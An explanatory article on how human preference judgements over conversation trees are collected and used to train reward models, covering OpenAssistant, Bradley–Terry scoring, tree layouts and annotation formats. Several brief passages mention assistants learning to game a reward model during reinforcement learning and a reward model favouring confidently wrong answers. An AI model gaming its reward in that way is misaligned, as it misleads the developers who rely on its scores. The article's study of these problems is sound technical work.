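# Ranking and rating assistant replies in conversation trees: annotation schemes, annotator agreement and reward-model training

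## Conversation trees, ranked replies and reward models

A chat assistant is a language model, a program that predicts text, that developers have trained further to answer requests. In part of that training, people called annotators read several candidate replies to the same message and record which ones they prefer. The developers use thousands of these judgements to train a second program, the reward model, which rates the quality of any reply with a single number. They then use these ratings to improve the assistant. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

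*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early version from OpenAI. The company hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank replies, and trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on the results. The contractors preferred the replies of a small InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Companies mostly keep such judgements private. The fullest public collection is *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), which contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, stored as trees. More than 13,500 volunteers produced nearly all of the messages.

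### A small tree

On the dataset's web page, OpenAssistant prints part of a real tree that begins with the question "Why can't we divide by 0?" The question has two answers. Under the second one somebody, writing as the user, complained that maths is confusing and brought up irrational numbers, and that message has an answer of its own. Trimmed to those five messages, with Q for the user's side and R for the assistant's, the tree looks like this:

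```
Q1
├── R1
└── R2
    └── Q2
        └── R3
```

A conversation tree is a branching record in which any message can have several alternative replies. A thread is one path from the opening prompt down to a message, and it reads as an ordinary conversation. For example, Q1, R2, Q2, R3 is a thread, and so is Q1, R1. No thread contains both R1 and R3, because whoever wrote R3 was continuing a conversation that did not include R1.

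R1 and R2 are sibling replies, alternative assistant replies to the same message with the same thread before them. OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked siblings. In the released data, an assistant reply can have a rank, which is 0 for the reply that people liked best, according to an earlier draft of OpenAssistant's web page. The rank compares a reply only with its siblings. R3 has no sibling in the trimmed tree, so there is nothing to rank it against.

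A reply with a rank of 0 is not necessarily good, since the better of two bad replies also gets that rank. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in preference data generally, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes all of them are wrong. A model can still learn from the comparison.

### Why replies compete only with their siblings

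R1 and R3 answer different questions, one about division by zero and the other about irrational numbers. An annotator who had to pick the better reply would be weighing the questions and the conversations leading up to them, along with the answers. Sibling replies share the same preceding conversation, so a preference between them still reflects the annotator's tastes and mistakes, but not differences in the difficulty of the question.

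The restriction also suits how assistants are used. At any moment an assistant has to continue one thread, so it helps to know which of two possible continuations is better. It hardly matters whether the assistant's best answer about zero is better than its best answer about irrational numbers.

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between replies to the same prompt, but the mathematics doesn't require this. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) found no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons this way. They argue that the two replies need not share a prompt because a reward model turns each prompt and reply together into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and learns to compute a score from that list. In more than 12,000 experiments, with six language models and two datasets, they found that comparisons across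 prompts can help. But the researchers set the amount of noise in the labels themselves, at six levels, so the experiments did not test whether a person can reliably judge an answer about zero to be better than an answer about irrational numbers. OpenAssistant's ranking task did not ask volunteers to make such comparisons either.

### From judgements to a reward model

Annotators can record their judgments in several forms. A ranking orders sibling replies from best to worst. A rating scores one reply on a fixed scale, such as the 1-to-7 scale for overall quality that Ouyang and colleagues used to evaluate their models. A graded preference records which of two replies is better and by how much, for instance on an eight-step scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better".

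For training, developers usually reduce these annotations to pairs, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one. A ranking of four replies contains six pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine replies for each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

The reward model is typically a language model with a different final layer. In an ordinary language model, this layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next piece of text. Developers replace it with a small layer that outputs a single number. The input is a thread and one candidate reply. In training, the model scores both replies of a pair, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the preferred reply's score rises relative to the other's. The trained model can then score replies that no annotator has seen, which is necessary because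 an assistant in training produces new replies far faster than people could read them.

Reinforcement learning is one of the two main ways to steer an assistant with these scores. The assistant writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm changes the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO and subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the assistant moved further from the model it started as. Without such a penalty, the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

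The other way, best-of-N sampling, leaves the assistant's parameters alone. The assistant writes N replies, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This takes roughly N times the computation for each answer, and Lambert notes that companies often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chat products. Best-of-N depends on nothing but which reply comes out on top. Reinforcement learning is more demanding, since the size of a score can affect how strongly the algorithm pushes. (A hybrid, rejection sampling, picks the top replies in the same manner and then trains the assistant to imitate them.)

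In early 2023, RLHF attracted most of the interest in this later phase of training. It is now one of several parts, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that uses RLHF for open-ended quality that no program can verify. The team put RLHF last because they considered a preference score the easiest of their rewards to game. They collected no new human judgements and used an existing open reward model. Over the RLHF stage, the assistant's win rate against an older GPT-4, as judged by another language model, rose from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative-writing prompts and from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard general prompts. The team left out prompts with complicated instructions because the reward model could not reliably tell whether a reply had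 met all the constraints.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model's scores get their meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Chess ratings rest on essentially the same idea. Each item i has a score r_i, and the chance that a judge prefers i to j depends only on the difference between the two scores:

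P(i preferred to j) = sigmoid(r_i − r_j), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If one reply scores 3 and its sibling scores 2, the model predicts that an annotator will prefer the first about 73% of the time, since 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same 73%. Because annotators compare only siblings, adding 100 to the score of every reply under only one prompt would not change the prediction for any training pair. So the scores have no natural zero, and the comparisons do not determine how replies to different prompts compare with each other.

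The Rufus-Air team scored three public datasets with one reward model. Rejected replies averaged 12.1 in a collection of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous assistants, while preferred replies averaged −4.2 in HH-RLHF, an older dataset of much shorter replies. Chang and colleagues warn against using such figures to rank the datasets. Reward scores have no built-in zero, so anyone who needs one has to set it, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they shifted their scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0. The Rufus-Air recipe was less careful, because it penalized over-long replies only where the raw score was positive, which makes the penalty's effect depend on where zero happens to lie.

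Sun and colleagues also spell out what the formula assumes about annotators. They assume that every reply has a fixed true value, and that each annotator sees that value with a personal bias added and picks the reply that then looks better. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two replies is assumed to follow a logistic distribution across annotators, which is bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, the 73% is the share of annotators who would choose the first reply. Replacing the logistic distribution with a standard normal one gives an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which a difference of 1 would mean that 84% of annotators choose the first reply.

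On this account, disagreement measures how close two replies are in score, so an even split among annotators means the scores are equal. The formula gives the same result whether all annotators are indifferent or half firmly prefer one reply and half firmly prefer the other, and a reward model trained on such pairs also fails to distinguish the two cases.

Preference datasets also contain few comparisons per reply. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where 130 assistants took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per assistant. That is enough to estimate each assistant's score directly. A reply in a typical preference dataset is compared with one other reply, once, and even in a ranking of four it is compared with only three. This is too little to determine its score, so the reward model has to infer the score from the text, using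 what it has learned from similar replies elsewhere in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the formula as a local approximation and regards scores as underdetermined for replies unlike those in the data.

### Four replies, three annotators

Take one prompt with four sibling replies, A to D. Three annotators rank them independently.

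| Annotator | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | A | C | D |
| 3 | A | C | D | B |

All three annotators rank A above C and C above D, but they disagree about B, which annotator 2 places first and annotator 3 places last. B may be a lively answer with a factual error that only annotator 3 caught, or it may be sound and annotator 3 disliked the tone. The rankings do not include the reason for the disagreement or show by how much each annotator preferred A to C.

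Conflicts like this are common. Kilcher and colleagues gave each set of replies to several independent annotators because they thought human preferences varied too much to rely on one person's opinion. A developer with these three rankings has to decide which single order to train the reward model on, and how far to trust the trained model's scores.

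## Laying out the tree: where to branch, how many replies, and who writes them

Before annotators can rank replies, someone has to choose which conversation to continue, how many replies to collect, and who or what will write them. These choices determine which replies can be compared, and a reward model can learn only from those comparisons.

### How OpenAssistant's volunteers grew a tree

Because volunteers tend to leave, Kilcher and colleagues split the work into small tasks instead of asking anyone to write a whole conversation. Each task added one item to one tree: an opening prompt, an assistant reply, a follow-up from the user's side, a set of labels for a message, or a ranking of sibling replies. Volunteers chose a type of task or took a random one, weighted towards whatever the project lacked. If someone left after ten minutes, the project kept everything they had finished. The messages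 in one thread could therefore come from several people. In the tree about dividing by zero, the person who complained that maths is confusing may not have asked the opening question.

Each tree passed through a series of states. Writing opening prompts was especially popular, so a lottery picked which ones would grow. In the *initial prompt review* state, several volunteers checked the prompt, because all later work on the tree is wasted if the prompt is spam. Trees with bad prompts moved to the *aborted low-grade* state and were removed from the dataset. Trees with good prompts moved to the *growing* state, in which volunteers wrote, labelled and ranked replies until the tree reached its maximum size or met another stopping rule. The tree then entered its *end* state. A moderator could also halt a tree.

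The team changed the settings during the project. The published ones, current when the paper came out, were these:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Maximum depth of a tree | 5 |
| Maximum replies to any message | 2 |
| User follow-ups to each assistant reply | 1 |
| Target size of a tree | 9 messages |
| Reviews of each message | 3 |
| Rankings required for each set of siblings | 3 |

The software sent writers first to messages with fewer than two replies, so that annotators would have siblings to rank. Deleting a message can do more damage in a tree than in a separate conversation, because moderators also have to delete everything below it, however good it is.

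The released dataset has 66,497 trees, but 52,159 of them are single prompts still waiting in the lottery. Another 10,968 are complete and contain 92,365 messages, or about 8.4 each, a little under the target of nine. The dataset has more user messages (91,829) than assistant messages (69,614) because of the single prompts. Without them, there are about 1.75 assistant replies for every user message, close to the limit of two. Kilcher and colleagues recommend using only the complete trees for most purposes.

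### What nine messages buy

Suppose a prompt gets two replies, each reply gets one follow-up, and each follow-up gets two replies. That makes nine messages, OpenAssistant's target:

```
Q1
├── R1
│   └── Q2
│       ├── R3
│       └── R4
└── R2
    └── Q3
        ├── R5
        └── R6
```

Annotators can compare only three sibling pairs among the nine messages (R1 with R2, R3 with R4, and R5 with R6). At the published settings, this tree takes 45 tasks: nine to write the messages, 27 to review them and nine to rank the replies.

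A set of n sibling replies contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs rises steeply as more replies share a parent. Nine messages arranged as one prompt and eight replies give 28 pairs. Intermediate designs are also possible, such as four replies to the prompt, a follow-up to one of them, and three replies to that follow-up.

| Layout of nine messages | Assistant replies | Sibling pairs | Pairs after the first turn |
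|---|---|---|---|
| Two replies, both continued, two replies each | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Four replies, one continued, three replies | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Eight replies to the opening prompt | 8 | 28 | 0 |

The count of 28 overstates how much information the wide layout provides, because the pairs within a ranking are not independent. If an annotator puts A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C. Eight replies have 40,320 possible orders, and identifying one of them takes about 15 yes-or-no answers. The deep tree's three separate pairs provide three answers. By this measure, the wide tree provides about five times as much information as the deep one, not nine times, and all of it concerns a single opening prompt.

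The wide tree does not take much more work to judge. With three annotators on each set of siblings, they read 24 replies in total across three ranking tasks. For the deep tree, they read 18 replies across nine tasks, but they also have to read the threads leading up to R3, R4, R5 and R6.

The wide tree contains no replies that depend on an earlier exchange, so a reward model trained on it would get no examples of an assistant contradicting its earlier replies or ignoring what the user said two messages ago. It's hard to say how much that matters in practice. Anthropic's researchers found that their reward models predicted annotators' choices somewhat better at the first turn than at later ones, and that accuracy changed little after the first turn. But those models had trained on later turns, so the result does not show how well a model trained only on opening turns would predict choices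 later in a conversation.

OpenAssistant's narrow trees make more sense given the project's other aims. The team also wanted conversations for an assistant to imitate, and the deep tree contains four different two-turn conversations while the wide one contains none. The team was already collecting rankings to control quality, filter spam and select subsets of the data, and training reward models was a further use for them.

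### Following only the chosen reply

Other teams had one person chat live with a model and continued the conversation only from the reply that person preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered its helpful–harmless data (HH-RLHF) this way. At each turn, the annotator saw two replies, from one model or from two different ones, picked one, and wrote the next message in response to it. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

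DeepMind used more candidates for Sparrow, an assistant that could search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), annotators picked the best of several statements, with three or four options in the comparisons the paper describes in detail. In the four-way version, two candidates came with evidence from a search and two without, so the choice also showed whether searching was worthwhile. A model also generated candidates for the user's turns. The annotator picked the best user message, then the best reply to it, and the dialogue continued from each pick. This spares annotators from writing messages, but they have to choose among questions a model generated.

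*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models. Each participant saw replies from up to four models to an opening prompt and rated them all, and the highest-rated model continued the conversation. At each later turn, the participant saw two replies sampled from that model. The 8,011 conversations averaged 3.4 turns and produced 68,371 rated replies.

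This layout puts most of the comparisons at the start. Four replies give six pairs and two replies give one, so later turns supply only about 30% of PRISM's possible sibling pairs, even though they make up about 70% of its turns. The later pairs are also less informative because both replies come from the same model. Kirk and colleagues report that such replies are more alike in style and content than replies from different models, and that participants give them closer scores.

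In Meta's Community Alignment dataset (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*), annotators chose among four candidate replies at each of two to four turns. Some opening prompts were set in advance so that many people could judge the same replies. Annotators wrote the other opening prompts and every later user message. The dataset has 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in five countries, and at least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts.

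The Anthropic, Sparrow and PRISM designs collect no data on where a rejected reply would have led. Suppose a user asks a vague question, and one reply guesses what the user meant while the other asks for clarification. An annotator may well prefer the guess at first impression because it looks like an answer, even if asking would have led to a better conversation two messages later.

Continuing each thread from the preferred reply also means that the reward model is trained on few conversations in which the assistant has already answered badly and has to recover. In Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, annotators chose the better reply and the threads improved as they went on. In the conversations meant to expose harmful behaviour, annotators chose the *more* harmful reply, to see how far they could push the model, and the threads got worse. Bai and colleagues believe that this difference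 made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They advise teams who want harmless assistants to have annotators mostly continue from the better reply, but doing so removes many of the threads in which an assistant has already started to misbehave and ought to stop.

OpenAssistant's trees continue from both sibling replies. In the nine-message example, R2 gets a follow-up and two further replies even if everyone ranked it below R1. But no annotator judges whether the conversation through R2 turned out better than the one through R1, and different volunteers may have written the follow-ups, Q2 and Q3.

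To make that judgement, people have to continue several branches and compare the results. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 earlier PRISM participants to do this. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw replies from four models and chose a favourite. They then continued the conversation with all four models side by side, for at least two minutes or about five turns, and ranked the four conversations. The team had fine-tuned two of the models on PRISM's ratings. These two models' odds of being chosen on the opening reply were 1.46 and 1.31 times those of the plain model, and their odds of being ranked first after the full conversations were 1.7 and 1.6 times as high. The fourth model, which had a description of the participant in its instructions, did worse than the plain model both times.

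In these short conversations, the opening replies alone would have put the four models in the right order. This is reassuring for comparing models, but less so for training a reward model, which has to judge individual replies. The averages can stay the same even when many participants change their minds between the first reply and the last.

A more expensive option is to have models grow the whole tree and bring in people afterwards. In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) built such trees for conversations that mix text and images. At each step, models drafted ten follow-up questions, and the system typically kept one to three. The models then drafted more than ten answers to each, and the system kept two to four. Two questions with three answers each make six branches per step and 7,776 threads after five steps, so the team pruned the trees before annotators saw them. They ended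 up with about 52,600 conversations from 15,604 opening questions.

Chen and colleagues had annotators rate single turns and then whole conversations. They found that replies can score well individually while the conversation drifts in style and omits steps the user needed. Ranking sibling replies cannot reveal this kind of failure. However, models wrote the follow-up questions, and a real user who noticed a missing step might have asked for it.

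### Who writes the replies

People wrote most of OpenAssistant's replies, whereas the replies that OpenAI's contractors ranked for InstructGPT came from a model. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this difference weakened OpenAssistant's reward models.

Their results with reinforcement learning were mixed. They compared two assistants based on the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, one trained only to imitate good conversations and one with reinforcement learning added. On a chat test judged by a language model, reinforcement learning raised the Elo rating from 979 to 1,068, a gap that corresponds to winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. The average on a set of language-understanding tests rose slightly, from 68.0 to 68.5. Scores fell from 0.52 to 0.51 on OpenAI's collection of evaluations and from 0.20 to 0.15 on HumanEval, a programming test. Many users told the team that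 the assistants trained with reinforcement learning followed instructions more closely, but the gains were smaller and less uniform than those reported for InstructGPT.

The suspicion is plausible because a reward model has to score text written by the assistant being trained. Replies from two volunteers may differ in effort, spelling, knowledge and length, while two samples from one model are likely to be equally fluent and may differ only in a single wrong fact. A reward model could do well at ranking the volunteers' replies by recognizing careless writing, which would not help it rank the model's samples.

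But the two projects differed in other ways. OpenAI paid contractors to rank four to nine replies at a time, while OpenAssistant relied on volunteers and its published settings allowed two replies. Kilcher and colleagues offered the explanation as a hypothesis and planned to test it by collecting rankings of their own model's replies. The project banned people who pasted in answers from ChatGPT and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but the team warned that some machine-written text probably remained among the "human" replies.

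Anthropic had the opposite mismatch. It trained its reward models only on replies written by models, then tested them on pairs written by people. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the writer admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was a confident explanation with several errors, including the claim that there are 270 electors in all (270 is the number needed to win). The reward model scored the second much higher. Bai and colleagues think the cause may be that the model had not been trained on replies written by people. Another possible cause is that annotators seldom checked facts, which would train a reward model to score confident answers highly whoever wrote them.

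One advantage of using a model to write replies is that a team can replace it as it improves. Anthropic began with a 52-billion-parameter model that had no training on human preferences. It then showed annotators replies that an early reward model had selected, usually from 16 samples. Finally, it moved to assistants trained with reinforcement learning, which it updated roughly every week. According to Anthropic's own reward model, these changes added many more good replies to the data.

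Better replies are harder to tell apart, though. The reward model was less accurate on pairs in which both replies scored highly. The researchers give three possible reasons: the differences are subtler, the training data contain few such pairs, and the scores are closer together to begin with.

A team can also add candidates that nobody has to write or read. When Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow's reward model, they added a random reply from elsewhere in the data to each comparison, as an option that should lose. This taught the model to penalize off-topic answers. Although the replies come from different threads, comparing them is easy because a reply to someone else's question is almost always worse.

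### Making the candidates differ

If all four candidates say much the same thing, an annotator's choice among them reveals little about what the annotator prefers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, adding more annotators won't show who would have preferred it.

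The team measured how common this problem is with two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy). They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among replies written to represent different positions on these scales, and people's choices varied widely within every country. They then gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers were on the secular and self-expressive side, where only 41% of the people's scores fell.

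Sampling four replies instead of one did not add much variety in values. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four contained at least one reply with traditional values, and 30% contained at least one with survival values. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably increase the variety.

To fix this, the researchers asked one model for all four replies in a single request and told it that they should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because once a set contains one type of reply, another of the same type becomes less likely. The instruction did not name the four values, yet coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%.

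To see whether the variety matters for training, the team paired the prompts from PRISM with three sets of replies: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and deliberately varied replies from the same Llama model. For each of the four values, GPT-4o picked the reply that fitted the value better. The researchers adapted two Llama models to these choices with four methods and measured how often the adapted models beat the originals at expressing the value. Fine-tuning on either of the first two sets left this win rate close to chance, while fine-tuning on the deliberately varied replies raised it to between about 70% and 90%.

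This is strong evidence that the candidate replies, rather than the training methods, were limiting learning, but it is weaker evidence about human annotation. GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the final models, so a quirk in its judgement would be trained into the models and then scored as success. In a check on 120 hand-labelled pairs, it agreed with the labels 86% of the time on the traditional–secular scale and 78% on the other. It also applied one value consistently to every pair, unlike human annotators. None of the four methods trained a separate reward model, so the benefit for reward models is a reasonable inference rather than a tested result.

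Zhang and colleagues used the technique to collect the Community Alignment dataset. At the first turn, three of the four candidates are deliberately varied and the fourth is Llama's default reply, so annotators can always choose an ordinary answer. The technique is also compatible with OpenAssistant's hypothesis. A team that wants candidates to resemble its own assistant's writing can have that assistant write all of them and still ask for variety.

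### Branching inside a reply

Sibling replies can also share part of their text. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, studied preference data in which a model writes the beginning of a reply and then continues it in more than one way. Their trees look like conversation trees, but they branch inside a single response:

```
prompt
├── beginning 1
│   ├── ending 1a
│   └── ending 1b
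└── beginning 2
    ├── ending 2a
    └── ending 2b
```

Each path from the prompt to an ending is one complete reply, so this tree contains four replies and no second turn. In a conversation tree, all four would be siblings under the same message. In one of the researchers' examples, two recipes for a strawberry smoothie share a list of ingredients and differ only in the instructions. The researchers drew pairs of endings at random, so some pairs shared a beginning and others shared only the prompt. They compared this with the usual method, in which a model writes every reply independently.

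Their theory treats the possible replies to a prompt as points in a network. Two replies are linked if an annotator has compared them, or if they are similar enough that a pretrained model's score for one is informative about the other. To estimate how much better one reply is than another, a reward model in effect combines the links along a path between them, and each link adds uncertainty. The average uncertainty over pairs of replies measures how well the reward model generalizes.

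Whether shared beginnings reduce this uncertainty depends on the task. Imagine sorting all possible replies into M groups of similar size. In what the researchers call a highly diverse task, the uncertainty within a group shrinks in proportion to 1/M^α, with α between 0 and 1. If the similarity links are also noisy, then with n comparisons the bound on uncertainty is lower for trees than for independent replies by a factor that grows as

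(log n)^(1 − α) / log log n

Qiu and colleagues interpret this as the case of varied tasks and limited data. If the similarity links have almost no noise, independent replies do better instead. In the less diverse tasks they analysed, the two layouts perform equally well as the data grow.

The predicted advantage grows very slowly. For n = 20,000, the expression is about 1.4 when α = 0.5 and about 0.55 when α = 0.9, and the second value would favour independent replies. The theory leaves out constant factors, so these values can't be used to predict actual results. Under these assumptions, trees outperform independent replies with a large enough dataset, but the formula doesn't establish whether a dataset of ordinary size is enough.

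To test this, the researchers built about 20,000 pairs of each type for three tasks: general conversation, school mathematics and summaries of dialogues. GPT-4 served as the annotator. The trees had a maximum depth of three, with two branches at each split. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting assistants. The assistant trained with tree data won 74% of comparisons on conversation, 63% on mathematics and 58% on summaries, an average of 65%.

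The tree-trained reward model was also better at picking out the best of many replies. When the researchers fine-tuned an assistant on the reply this model scored highest out of N, results kept improving as N rose from 4 to 512. With the ordinary reward model, a larger N made little difference. Annotators could also read less, because they can skip the beginning that two replies share. This shortened the text left to judge by about 21% on average, but made almost no difference for summaries.

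GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the results here, as GPT-4o did in the experiment on varied candidates. The mathematics results provide some independent support, since the assistant trained with tree data also solved more problems correctly. However, the two datasets differed in randomness setting as well as shape. The model started tree replies at a higher setting than it used for independent replies, 1.4 against 1.2, and lowered it towards the end. Some of the gain may come from more varied beginnings, which a team could get without building a tree.

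None of this shows that a tree like OpenAssistant's trains a better reward model than separate conversations would. Qiu and colleagues leave multi-turn dialogues to future work. They point out that people already create branching conversations in chat products whenever they edit an earlier message. They suggest collecting comparisons between any two points in such a tree, so many of the comparisons would not be between siblings.

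## Choosing what annotators are asked to judge: best reply, full ranking, graded preference or rating

A developer who has collected several sibling replies must decide whether to ask annotators for the best one, a full ranking, graded preferences or ratings. The choice matters even though the answers are usually converted to pairs, because the formats record different amounts of information and people often judge the same replies differently when the format changes.

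### Four replies in four formats

Suppose an annotator reads four replies and likes A best, followed by B, C and D.

Suppose an annotator sees four replies, A to D, and picks A as the best. That yields three pairs (A over B, A over C and A over D), or K − 1 pairs for K replies. The data do not show how B, C and D compare with one another, so a reward model learns nothing from this prompt about telling a mediocre reply from a terrible one. If the annotator also picked D as the worst, the data would cover five of the six possible pairs, with only the order of B and C unknown.

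A full ranking of K replies gives all K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is six for four replies. An annotator who has read all four to find the best can order the rest without much more reading. However, a ranking doesn't show how much better one reply is than another, or whether any of them is good.

A graded preference records how much better one reply is than another, but only for one pair at a time. Comparing every pair among four replies takes six judgements, and these can contradict each other. Six either-or choices have 64 possible outcomes, and only 24 of those match an order of the four replies. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking screen prevents cycles, which keeps the data consistent but hides some of the annotator's uncertainty.

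With ratings, the annotator might give replies A, B, C and D scores of 6, 5, 5 and 2 out of 7. This yields five ordered pairs and a tie between B and C, even though the annotator slightly prefers B. But the scores also show that A is good and D is poor, which none of the other formats records.

| Format | Pairs from four replies | Missing from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 3 | Order of the other three, distances, overall quality |
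| Full ranking | 6 | Distances, overall quality |
| Graded preference | 1 per judgement | Overall quality, and any pair not judged |
| Rating of each reply | Up to 6, fewer with ties | Differences smaller than one step of the scale |

Teams can combine formats. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors score each reply from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then rank the whole set. For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues asked annotators whether each candidate reply was plausible and, if it came with evidence, whether the evidence supported it. The annotators then picked the single best reply.

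### Why six pairs are not six independent judgements

The six pairs in a ranking come from one reading of four texts, so their errors tend to be correlated. The three annotators in the earlier example ranked the replies A B C D, B A C D and A C D B. Annotators 2 and 3 disagree on three of the six pairs, but all three include B, and without B their rankings are identical. The disagreements could therefore come from a single judgment by annotator 3, who may have spotted a factual error in B or misread it, rather than from a broad difference in taste. A misreading could have made all three comparisons wrong.

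Six pairs from six unrelated prompts would be more informative than the six pairs in a ranking of four replies, because a mistake on one would not affect the others. Measured in yes-or-no answers, as with the wide and deep trees, the ranking provides about 4.6 answers' worth of information, and a choice of the best reply provides two.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran into this problem in training. In a ranking of nine replies, each reply appears in eight pairs. When they shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training examples instead of patterns that carry over to new ones. Processing all the pairs from one ranking together solved the problem. A dataset with 33,000 ranked prompts and several hundred thousand pairs is therefore better treated as 33,000 observations. For the same reason,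 a fair test of a reward model has to hold out whole prompts rather than individual pairs.

### What an order cannot tell a developer

Even perfect rankings omit how much better one reply is than another, which a developer needs to know. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units to the developer. Model B is better on the other two by only 0.2 units each, but it leads two to one when only wins are counted.

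Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only the order of replies within each prompt can always find the model the developer would prefer. Training usually can't improve every reply at once, so it has to trade off one prompt against another, and the order of replies would be the same whichever prompt mattered more. In one training run they tracked, the fit to 27% of the validation examples ended up worse than at the start, although the average fit improved.

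The Bradley–Terry model can partly recover how much better one reply is than another, since it infers the distance between them from how often people prefer one to the other. But it assigns similar distances to any two pairs in which people almost unanimously prefer one reply, even if one pair differs only by an obvious spelling mistake and the other contrasts correct medical advice with dangerous advice.

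Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs from five annotators. One pair with a high value (6.34, after adjusting for how freely each annotator spends) had one reply that answered a question about common data structures and another that contained only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A pair with a value of only 0.13 had two acceptable definitions of "nuclear family", one more formal than the other. Annotators reported that naming an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time for each item.

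A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. That shows the amounts aren't pure noise, but the test favours the model trained on amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also report more useful evidence, that training on amounts improved results on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark of assistant quality. But no money changed hands, and it's an assumption that a dollar means the same to an annotator judging a poem as to one judging medical advice.

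Most teams that want to know how much better one reply is than another use graded preferences instead. Strong preferences also seem to be more reliable than slight ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies to their own past ChatGPT queries on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better". With so few repeats, the gap could be partly luck, but it led the researchers to test their reward models only on the strong preferences.

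### Ratings against choices on the same replies

If ratings and choices measured the same thing, the higher-rated reply would also win a direct comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* with 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small early assistant. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated each reply on its own from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 saw the two replies together and chose the better one or "equal". Four people judged every item in each format, and the researchers merged three of their answers. They then converted the ratings into choices, so that the higher-rated reply won and equal ratings counted as a tie.

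The table shows the results of the 500 comparisons. The two formats match in the cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

| | Choice: equal | Choice: reply 1 | Choice: reply 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Reply 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Reply 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

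The matching cells add up to 40.6%. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, about 33% would have matched by chance.

Most of the mismatch comes from ties. In 45% of all comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner. In another 14.2% (7.8% plus 6.4%), the ratings favoured one reply and the choice favoured the other. These reversals matter more for training, because a reward model trained on pairs would usually skip the ties. Once ties are excluded, reversals make up about a third of the remaining comparisons, since both formats produced a winner in only 41.5% of all comparisons.

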